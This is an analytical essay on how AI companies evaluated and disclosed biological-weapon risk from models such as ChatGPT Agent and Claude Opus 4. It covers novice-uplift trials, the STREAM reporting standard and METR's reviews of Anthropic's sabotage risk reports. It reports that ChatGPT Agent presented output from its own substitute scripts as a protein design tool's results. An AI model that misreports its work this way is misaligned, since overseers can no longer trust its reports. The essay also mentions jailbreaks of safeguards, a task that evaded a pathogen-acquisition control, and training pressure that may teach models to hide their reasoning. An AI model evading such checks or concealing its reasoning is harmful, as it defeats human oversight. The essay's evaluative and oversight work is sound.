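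Suppose each new model gains 3 points on a test that cannot reliably detect a difference of less than 8. No model will look clearly better than the one before it, yet after five releases the total gain is 15 points. A developer that only asks whether its new model is much more dangerous than the last one will answer "no" every time and eventually pass the threshold without noticing.

The remedy is to compare every model with the same baseline. OpenAI has one in principle, the tools available in 2021. But someone could accept the whole accumulation argument and still think the threshold was crossed at o3, at ChatGPT Agent or two models later. Deciding between these would require measuring how much each model helps novices compared with 2021 tools, but most of OpenAI's published tests compared the model with experts or with other models.

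### The test results

For several of the biology tests, OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it had trained not to refuse dangerous requests.

| Test | Comparison | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on five stages of making a biological threat | No human score given | Above 20% on every stage, like o3 with browsing |
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions with images | Average human score of 40% | Above it, but no higher than earlier models |
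| 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols | Median expert 42%; expert consensus 54% | Below both, but the highest of the models tested |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 80th-percentile expert 63%; expert consensus 80% | Above 63%, but not above 80% |
| Designing a new biological threat, with experts | OpenAI's Critical threshold | No session rated Critical |

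The protocol questions are probably the question set closest to bench work. Each introduces a serious error into a published protocol, describes the failed result and asks how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience supplied the human scores. OpenAI had previously reported a score of 43% for o3 with browsing, just above the median expert. In July, it reported that o3 scored below the median expert after further routine data cleaning to remove contamination, which includes answers that a model can simply look up.

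The tacit knowledge questions cover things that people usually learn only by working in the field or trying the procedure themselves. Every model that OpenAI compared on this test beat an 80th-percentile expert. That sounds alarming, but it can't explain why ChatGPT Agent in particular deserved a new rating.

Eight members of the AI team at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, examined the model more closely and found it roughly equal to o3, except on tasks that require finding and combining many sources. On a sample of virology questions, ChatGPT Agent could answer the 10 that o3 could answer and failed the 15 that o3 usually failed. It did better than o3 on 10 questions from World-Class Biology, a set of questions that only a few scientists could answer. SecureBio had picked ones that depend mainly on searching the literature and that o3 typically gets wrong. ChatGPT Agent answered 4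 correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over 10 runs.

If ChatGPT Agent had only o3's 15% chance on each question, it would still get four or more of the ten right about 5% of the time. The improvement is therefore probably real, but ten questions are too few to measure it. Choosing questions that o3 gets wrong also biases the comparison against o3.

The product seemed to change during SecureBio's testing and began to answer after a single short step of reasoning. It then scored below o3 on two unpublished question sets. It was almost perfect at designing DNA fragments for a common assembly technique, and it partly completed a task that involved evading an established control to obtain a pathogen. When it could not run a protein design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's. Two virologists spent about ten hours trying to get dangerous help from the product.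 They reported that users could combine more steps in a single request than with earlier models, which gave "a clearer pathway to potential harm".

OpenAI also asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only version. On average, they rated its success at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. It answered questions almost as well as a specialist but did worse on tasks it had to carry out itself. The experts expected graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields to benefit most. An undergraduate with some biology would still need laboratory skills and judgment, and even a semi-experienced person could lose months of work and thousands of dollars to the model's errors. They thought the real threat would come from a resourceful, persistent novice.

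That last finding does not clearly match the threshold, which OpenAI defines by how much a model helps novices. A graduate student with laboratory experience is not a novice, and most real novices would not persist for months. Whether the experts described a model that meets the High threshold depends on whom OpenAI counts as a novice.

### A trial with the safeguards switched on

OpenAI tested novices directly. A contractor recruited people with science and engineering backgrounds outside biology, who took two one-hour quizzes about making abrin (a plant toxin) or anthrax. They could use ChatGPT Agent for one quiz and only search engines and similar resources for the other. The average score on abrin was 50.5% with the model and 44.7% without it. On anthrax, it was 36.9% with the model and 37.8% without it.

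OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect of 0.6 standard deviations, or roughly 15 percentage points here, and concluded that the model had no such effect. The data support that conclusion but are also compatible with a smaller effect. Given the published margins of error, the true difference on the abrin quiz could plausibly be anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 15.

The greater limitation is that participants used an early version of the product with its safeguards in place, so the quizzes measured what a novice could get out of ChatGPT Agent despite its refusals and filters. OpenAI reasonably used the results as evidence that the safeguards worked. But a capability threshold concerns what a model could do *without* safeguards, and a poor score from someone whose questions the model refuses is weak evidence of that. Anthropic's planning trial for Opus 4 was smaller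 but more relevant to the company's threshold, because it used a version with no safeguards.

### No published rule for the verdict

The results do not establish whether ChatGPT Agent had crossed the High threshold. The near-specialist answers, the tacit knowledge score and the improvement in search suggest that it might have. But the model could not match a median expert at fixing a protocol, and it made errors that a novice would struggle to spot. Readers who believe that novices mainly lack information will give more weight to the first group of results than those who believe that novices mainly lack practical skill.

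A published rule might have settled the matter for OpenAI's purposes, though perhaps not for everyone else's. The framework provides for "indicative thresholds" on automated tests. In the system card, OpenAI gave human scores for comparison but did not specify which results counted as High, how many tests a model had to pass, or how to weigh a pass on one test against a failure on another. Anthropic had not published a rule for combining its tests either, but it had set thresholds for most of them.

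OpenAI was more open than Anthropic about its threat model. It said it was most worried about novices making a known biological threat and experts doing the same with direct help. It also predicted that an attacker would need weeks or months of repeated questioning. It withheld the detailed list of steps, along with an internal report on the safeguards that it thought could help attackers. OpenAI gave government institutes in the US and UK early access and asked them to attack the safeguards, but it published no verdict from either on whether the model was High. The British institute found seven universal jailbreaks, which OpenAI then patched. This was a useful check on the safeguards, but it did not test the High rating that made them necessary.

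The protections had a drawback for users because they flagged some harmless responses. One automated system picked out conversations about biology, and a second model checked whether each response was dangerous. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second model caught 84% of the dangerous content, but 35% of what it flagged was not dangerous. OpenAI accepted these errors to miss fewer real threats, and planned to give vetted researchers a less restricted version.

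### Praise for the precaution, doubts about the reasons

Teran wrote *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. She praised OpenAI for assigning the High rating without definitive evidence of risk, and for the detailed system card and extensive outside red-teaming. She was less sure how the safeguards would work in practice, and asked how well they would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers, and how quickly it would detect someone with bad intentions.

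Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, compared the scores with those of earlier models and found that ChatGPT Agent performed much like o3. He agreed that it might have dangerous abilities in biology, but he thought the same was true of o3. He also thought OpenAI had never explained why o3 did not give novices meaningful help, and he found it very unclear which results would have concerned the company. OpenAI had not explicitly said whether it met its own High standard for security. Still, he judged its work similar in quality to Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's, and better than every other developer's.

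Teran and Stein-Perlman can both be right, because Teran was mainly judging how OpenAI behaved under uncertainty, while Stein-Perlman was mainly judging whether it had justified its conclusion. But if Stein-Perlman is right about o3, OpenAI's precaution came three months late. Luca Righetti, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, noted that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. OpenAI could argue that search made ChatGPT Agent more useful to an attacker, which SecureBio's results partly support, and that o3 already had early versions of the safeguards. Neither point explains why a model "on the cusp" in April did not warrant the same precaution as its successor in July.

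This criticism counts against the charge of advertising. A company that wanted to boast of a dangerous model could have done so in April and cited a result about beating expert virologists.

### Four companies in three months

Fortune described the risk with more certainty than OpenAI had. The day after the launch, Nolan (2025) wrote in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* that the rating meant the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. OpenAI had written that it lacked definitive evidence of this. Further down, the article reported that the rating was precautionary.

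Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, contributed to the mixed message. He wrote on social media that "the risk is very real", and then that the company "can't say for sure" that the model could enable a novice to cause severe harm. He added that releasing the model without safeguards would have been deeply irresponsible. These statements are consistent, but the first is much more attention-grabbing.

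Other declarations soon followed. On 1 August, Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Report* describes the company's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, as levels at which models may pose heightened risks without added safeguards. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Deep Think may have reached the "early warning alert threshold" for the first level of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An early warning is supposed to come before a model reaches the level itself, so this was a weaker claim than saying Deep Think had reached it. Google had concluded that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not reach any of the levels.

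OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August and gave its reasoning version the same precautionary High rating as ChatGPT Agent. Fortune (2025) reported that Elon Musk's company xAI had launched Grok 4 in July without publishing any safety testing, even though xAI had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to be transparent about its risk assessments. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, more than a month after the launch. Stein-Perlman then counted xAI as the fourth company, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to say that its most powerful models might have dangerous abilities in biology.

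This makes advertising a weaker explanation for the declarations as a group, because a boast is less useful when the main competitors can all make it. The timing also has a more ordinary explanation. Models now beat experts on most biology tests, as Righetti noted in his essay for METR. Several companies had built models of similar strength, so at about the same time they could no longer cite poor scores as reassurance. If xAI had meant the warning mainly as promotion, it would presumably have issued it at the launch, when people were paying attention. OpenAI also reported in the same system card that ChatGPT Agent was below High in cybersecurity and no better than its predecessors at AI research, two abilities that would attract customers and investors more than skill with pathogens.

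Imitation could also explain this cluster. After Anthropic and OpenAI had declared their best models potentially dangerous, a rival that stayed silent risked looking careless or behind. The dates are consistent with either this motive or a shared technical cause, and both may have played a part.

As more developers made these declarations, each one also became less informative, because observers learn almost nothing from a label that every leading developer applies to every new top model. Adding safeguards to all of these models may still be good policy, but observers need other evidence of danger, and the best evidence would come from testing novices in a laboratory.

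### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

While the companies were making these announcements, the research nonprofit Active Site was running such a study, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The results came out six months later in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which describes the study as the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind.

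The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to a group that could use the internet but no AI, and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and the researchers added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out in August. The paper does not list ChatGPT Agent. Unlike OpenAI's quiz participants, the AI group used models without safety classifiers.

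Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in. They then had 39 sessions of four hours each in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and participants had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Three of them formed the core:

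- cell culture, or keeping human cells alive and growing over several generations;
- molecular cloning, which meant assembling pieces of DNA into two specified plasmids, small rings of DNA;
- virus production, using a virus that does not cause disease.

The other two tasks were a warm-up exercise in micropipetting (measuring tiny volumes of liquid) and measuring the amount of a particular RNA molecule. The main outcome, registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies. Staff at several developers advised on the design, but the funders had no authority over it. The advance registration and blind grading would also have made the result hard to steer.

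| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome, with a success rate 0.79 times the other group's (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances of success by three quarters or more than doubling them. Among all 153 participants, none of the differences on individual tasks was statistically significant, though cell culture came close. Among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions, the AI group did significantly better at cell culture, with a success rate of 80% compared with 63%. It also succeeded at that task about six days sooner.

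Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These analyses point to a modest benefit, but they deserve less weight than the registered outcome because researchers who can choose an analysis after seeing the data have more chances to find an apparent effect.

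Records of the participants' activity help explain the result. The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image. For molecular cloning, the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and the novices would have had trouble noticing. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, presumably because videos show how to handle cells in a way that text cannot.

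*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger benefit on work done entirely at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Both findings can be right, because knowing the correct answer and doing the lab work are different skills.

### What the null result does to the precaution

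Sceptics can fairly cite the trial because it tested the kind of help that OpenAI's threshold describes, using models close to ChatGPT Agent without their classifiers, and found no significant improvement in the main outcome. The result should reduce confidence that the models of that summer had crossed the threshold. The size of that reduction depends on how much help counts as "meaningful", which OpenAI never specified.

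The trial had less statistical power than its designers had intended. They had assumed that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, but only about 6% of all participants did. With so few successes, the trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%, and only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling, which would have raised it to about 12%.

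Suppose an observer thought beforehand that AI was equally likely to make no difference or to triple the odds. A trial like this would come out null about 95% of the time if AI made no difference, and 27% of the time if it tripled the odds. After a null result, the probability of tripling is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.95), or 22%. The same calculation for a doubling of the odds gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95), or 40%. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one, which might well matter for a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

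It also measured the average novice, whereas OpenAI's experts had worried about resourceful and persistent novices. Participants worked part-time for eight weeks at hourly pay, while a determined novice might work for months. They did not have to plan an attack, obtain dangerous material or set up a laboratory. AI might help more with some of those steps than with handling cells, as SecureBio's test on obtaining a pathogen suggests. But leaving them out also overstates what the novices could do, because a real attacker would have to complete every step and join them together.

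OpenAI also could not have known the result in July. While the trial was under way or its results were still unpublished, 77 forecasters tried to predict the outcome, including superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), biosecurity experts and virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was a 27% success rate with AI and 12% without. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 40% and 30%. If most specialists expected AI to roughly double a novice's chances, it was not unreasonable for a company to prepare for that possibility.

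The same forecasters initially estimated a 0.3% chance that humans would cause a major outbreak in 2028, accidentally or deliberately, with "major" defined as at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars in damage. Of the 65 who responded again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked what they would estimate if a later trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without, and the median rose to 0.7%. That is 0.4 percentage points above the initial estimate, or 400 more expected deaths in a single year for an outbreak that kills 100,000 people. The forecasters could be badly wrong about such rare events, but if they are even roughly right, it is worth frustrating some biologists to avoid a small chance of raising the risk by that much.

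The precaution may therefore have been sensible even if ChatGPT Agent was never above the threshold. Righetti, who co-wrote the study, argued in an essay published with the results that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because reliable classifiers take months to build and improve with use. But the trial counts against confident statements such as Barak's that the risk was "very real", and it gave OpenAI good reason to explain whether it still thought models of that generation belonged at High.

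### Why the trial cannot clear later models

By late 2026 the models in the trial were more than a year old, and better models could remove some of the obstacles it exposed. For example, wrong DNA sequences held back the AI group in molecular cloning, and ChatGPT Agent had already done almost perfectly on SecureBio's fragment design task. Hong and colleagues point to newer biology systems that make far fewer errors in analysing sequences. They caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, since users will become more skilled and developers will build easier-to-use tools on top of the models.

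Other obstacles may last longer, since a better model does not give a novice steady hands. Forecasters who had seen the results expected little change. They predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts deserve some weight, but many of the same people had just misjudged the first trial, and forecasters have tended to underestimate how quickly AI improves on written tests.

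More trials would be better evidence than either argument. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site committed to repeating and refining its method. The first study cost $1.9 million, a small sum in AI development, but it took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while participants were in the laboratory. Righetti proposed running a trial about every six months, each covering several models, and using the results to check the quicker tests that companies run before each release. He warned that this works only if a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release. A company that has published a model's weights cannot recall them after seeing the trial results.

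## What the reports leave out, and who may read the rest

Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent both came with long system cards, but readers could not derive either company's verdict from the results it published. Outsiders have tried to deal with such gaps by comparing the public report with a list of what a good report should contain, or by reading the unredacted text and publishing an opinion of it.

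### The STREAM standard

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer should disclose about its chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for a model. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. The paper cites the CONSORT guidelines, which tell researchers what to report about a clinical trial, as a precedent. It also cites the drug company Merck as a warning, because Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

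STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories:

- Threat relevance (three criteria): who might do harm and how, which scores would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and one sample question with an answer.
- Test construction, grading and scoring (nine): the number and type of questions, who or what marked the answers, and how far the markers agreed.
- Elicitation (three): the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and how testers drew out its full ability.
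- Model performance (three): average or best scores, margins of error, and results under other test conditions.
- Baseline performance (five): how well people did on the same test and who they were, or why a human comparison would not make sense.
- Interpretation (five): the overall conclusion and the evidence for it, the results that would have changed it, predictions about near-term models, the time staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

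A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. Some criteria are alternatives (for example, one set applies if people mark the answers and another if a model does), so no test has to satisfy more than 23 criteria.

STREAM does not require a developer to publish anything hazardous. The developer can leave out a sensitive detail and still get credit if it gives that detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's attestation in the report. Sharing the detail privately, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, is not enough without a published statement from the recipient.

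A developer can often redact part of a detail instead of all of it. McCaslin and colleagues wrote a mock exam question about enhancing a pathogen and blacked out the pathogen, the trait and the laboratory steps. They left in the question's structure, the approximate length of each deleted passage and the question's difficulty relative to the rest of the test. Readers can see that the test requires a long, ordered protocol rather than a single fact, but an attacker learns nothing useful.

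STREAM grades reporting, not safety. A report could get full marks for a badly designed test, although readers would then have the information to see its flaws. STREAM also covers only benchmarks and leaves out red-teaming and trials with human participants. That is a serious limitation for a case like Opus 4, where the planning trial was more informative than most of the question sets.

### Three reports from spring 2025

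*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the STREAM standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on the Claude 4 models and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate the standard. They were among the most detailed available, so the results describe the industry's better reports.

Two of the three researchers scored most of the tests independently, then all three met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary. Only one person made the initial assessment of the Gemini report. The researchers had all helped to write STREAM and acknowledged that reasonable people could score some items differently. Before finalising their assessments, they sent them to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections.

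The o3 report at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological threats. The count for the best-documented test was 11 of 23 in the Claude 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini 2.5 Pro report.

For each criterion, Reed and colleagues also recorded the best performance in any of the three reports. By that measure, the industry at least partly satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria and fully satisfied eight. A company could therefore have improved its report a good deal by copying what its rivals did best. For instance, Google gave margins of error for a virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no margins of error. When one company publishes a figure that another leaves out, danger is unlikely to be the reason for the omission.

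No report satisfied the other seven criteria, which included giving example questions, describing elicitation in full, and stating what results would have overturned the company's conclusion.

The lack of examples is a particular problem for the private set of 33 bioweapons knowledge questions in the Claude 4 report. Anthropic wrote that the questions covered biological weapons and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". That could describe either a quiz about historical facts or a demanding planning exercise, and readers can't know what a good score means without knowing which it was. One partly redacted question would have helped a lot. Contamination is a poor reason for withholding them all, since Anthropic could have published one question, retired it and kept the other 32 private.

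Changing a test's format can also mislead readers. The Virology Capabilities Test asks a model to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. OpenAI gave o3 a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, so o3 appeared to have made no progress. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

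OpenAI could hardly have followed that recommendation, because SecureBio published it after the o3 report. But OpenAI could have warned that the easier format might hide a difference between the models, just as it explained its changes to the laboratory protocol test. The omission matters because a test that hides a gain also hides the gradual build-up that OpenAI later cited when it rated ChatGPT Agent as High.

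### Results without reasons

A report could include every score and still not justify its conclusion. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, June 2025) made this complaint about the same three companies. One example was o3, which OpenAI had rated below High without explaining why. o3 matched or beat the experts on three of the four biology tests, and OpenAI described the fourth as close to saturation, the point at which scores no longer distinguish strong models from one another.

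He found similar gaps elsewhere. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help with the key bottlenecks in making a weapon, but the scores it published came from six multiple-choice tests, with no human comparison. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3 safeguards and repeatedly noted that it was weaker than Opus 4. That comparison does not show that Sonnet 4 is safe, because Opus 4 may be dangerous.

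The problem extended beyond biology. OpenAI based its verdict on hacking partly on the claim that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level challenges, but it never specified what score would have been sufficient. One of its products, deep research, solved 70% of the challenges without internet access. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 did "generally" better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three simulated networks, but did not give the scores. The older model had already passed two of the three.

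Stein-Perlman also argued that companies often test their models poorly and so underestimate them. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind raised a score on AI research tasks from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by giving the model several attempts instead of one. He chose these examples because they were striking, and he conceded that public information does not allow a systematic analysis. The examples show that elicitation can change scores greatly, but not how often companies do it badly. Meta's model did not turn out to be dangerous, although the company's original tests did not justify that conclusion.

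### Which omissions safety can explain

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers sometimes publish none of their chemical and biological results because they consider them sensitive. That can be a good reason, but it doesn't justify everything companies have left out.

| Omission | Does safety explain it? | What a developer could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Example questions | Partly, since a real question may describe a step towards a weapon | One question with the pathogen and method blacked out |
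| Full elicitation details | Partly, since some prompts and tools could help an attacker | The number of attempts and the kinds of tools, with an attestation for the rest |
| Results that would overturn the conclusion | Rarely | Score ranges for each test and a rough rule for combining them |
| Human comparison scores | No, if the test's creators have already published them | The scores, and a description of the people who took the test |
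| Changes to a test's format | No | A sentence on the change and its likely effect |

Google could have filled one of these gaps from published papers. Reed and colleagues looked up how human experts had scored on the tests in the Gemini report. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison favors the model on the virology test, because the experts took the harder version. Even so, readers would probably have reacted differently to Google's reassurance if the report had included these figures.

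The missing decision rules are the hardest omission to defend, because rules like those in McCaslin and colleagues' sample answer would not help anyone make a weapon. The sample answer describes an imaginary test on which science undergraduates average 60%. A score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill. A higher score would be weak evidence that it has that skill and would call for more tests. The imaginary company had registered these ranges with an outside party beforehand.

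Publishing some thresholds may take more care. Anthropic described a few of its own as sensitive, and a threshold for a particular task could reveal which step the company worries about. The company could still publish the number and redact the task. A rule for combining results needs even less detail, because it could refer to the tests by letter.

Companies also avoid publishing a rule because they do not want to be bound by one. The science is immature, and a rigid formula could force a bad decision. Reed and colleagues accept this and ask only for an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk than expected. The company could revise the set later. OpenAI already sets indicative thresholds internally. Outsiders want to see them in large part because publishing them would leave the company less free to reinterpret a bad score.

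Governments have started to ask for similar information. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance on the website of Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), calls on evaluators to state a test's purpose, methods, model configuration and uncertainty.

Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed over time and recommended repeating the comparison on newer models. Nobody appears to have published a score for a 2026 report against STREAM or any later version of it, so it is unclear whether the gaps of spring 2025 have closed.

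### METR reads the unredacted text

A checklist can show what a report leaves out, but someone has to read the missing material to judge whether it matters. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests making this safer by removing sensitive details that are not central to the results, restricting the most hazardous reports to evaluators with strong security, and using non-disclosure agreements.

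Anthropic tried outside review on a danger other than bioweapons. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) examined whether Claude models might take harmful actions on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It described the exercise as practice for obligations that the RSP might impose in future. Anthropic published the report in October 2025 with a review by its own staff and another by METR, the evaluation organisation. METR reviewed a second sabotage report in March 2026 and, in May, the part of a broader risk report that deals with automated research.

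These reviews therefore provide no evidence about whether Opus 4 could help a terrorist, but they do show what an outsider can achieve with access to material the public cannot see.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the full text and the redacted version. METR also saw a draft of the internal review, sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below a higher threshold for autonomy. It then gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. METR published the list but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

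METR considered what kind of material Anthropic had redacted, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the company's interests outweighed the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions small and justified on balance. Most concerned how Anthropic trains its models and filters their data, which competitors would like to know. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a summary of the evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than earlier models.

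The next report had five redacted passages. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that publishing any of them would have some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. But it thought Anthropic could have released some information from one passage with little downside. It also noted that a passage labelled as intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive, and that the "public safety" label on another should also have mentioned operational security.

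Four of the five redactions were for "intellectual property protection" and one was for public safety. METR's opinion makes it much less likely that Anthropic was using a commercial excuse to hide bad news. Anthropic's own explanations could not have reassured a suspicious reader in the same way.

### Errors that only a reviewer could find

METR's access also led to corrections. One of METR's questions was about the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Developers read this text for signs of bad intentions, but penalising a model during training for what it writes there may teach it to conceal its reasons. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on its models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

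Another error concerned a survey. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research, mainly because none of 16 employees thought it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with modest improvements to its tools. The March review noted that three had initially called this likely and two had thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that one of the five never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

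METR found more serious weaknesses in the survey than one miscounted answer. The lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50%, so someone who thought there was a 45% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher would have given the same answer as someone who thought it impossible. The survey's wording also hinted at the expected result, and Anthropic followed up only with people who had given the more worrying answers. METR received summaries of those conversations and saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

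In its summary of the original review, METR (2026) wrote that it would "likely disagree" that the risk was very low if it had to rely only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed with the conclusion because its own tests supported it and because nobody had reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research in the months since its release. This is good evidence that METR did not simply accept Anthropic's case. But when a company makes an announcement about an unreleased model, a reviewer cannot cite months of uneventful public use.

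### What METR could not check

METR mostly examined what Anthropic gave it. In 2025 it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4, even though these were among the few redacted details that affected its assessment. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to its questions, but by publication it had spoken to only one volunteer, whose account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's.

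*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes most outside work on AI safety as assessment rather than verification of specific claims, partly because companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. METR's reviews fit that description. It is useful for a reviewer to attest that an argument seems reasonable, but that is weaker than attesting that they repeated the test and got the same score.

The largest gap for declarations about bioweapons was that METR did not review either of the two sections on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR said it lacked the relevant expertise. A group with that expertise, such as SecureBio, might be a better choice, but companies already use SecureBio's tests, and a reviewer should not have to judge evidence from its own tests.

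METR's independence also had limits. Anthropic supplied the drafts and invited METR's comments, and no outside authority assigned METR to the task. METR does not mention payment in its reviews of October 2025 and March 2026. Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic checked each review before publication. It made no changes in 2025. In March 2026, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and said the change did not affect its main conclusions.

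Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of either 2026 review. This is a bad arrangement because favourable reviews are less informative when the company can suppress unfavourable ones. Anthropic reduced the damage by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared. The May review is also some reassurance, because it was critical enough that a company inclined to use its veto might well have done so. METR said it wanted future agreements to cover only the removal of confidential information.

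### The terms in Anthropic's 2026 policy

The RSP now sets better terms for outside reviewers. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic promises that they can publish anything, including criticism of the company's conduct, except confidential information. They receive the whole text except what Anthropic must remove to obey the law or protect its legal rights, and the company cannot withhold a passage from them merely because it is sensitive. Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days, and the comments must cover the redactions as well as the argument.

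Reviewers need relevant expertise and cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. Their income and reputation also should not depend entirely on working with Anthropic and similar companies. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but since a revision in April 2026 it has needed approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who can elect some of the company's directors.

The public version of each risk report must mark every redaction and, where possible, give a brief reason. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, does this in footnotes. In one, Anthropic says it removed content to protect intellectual property. At least 200 employees must also receive each report unredacted. They could object if the public version were misleading, although their jobs depend on the company.

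These terms guarantee a review only in narrow circumstances. The report must cover a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, which roughly means that the model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers or that automation has doubled the speed of AI progress. The redactions must also be so extensive that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge the conclusion. Anthropic's leadership, its board or the Trust decides whether the redactions are that extensive.

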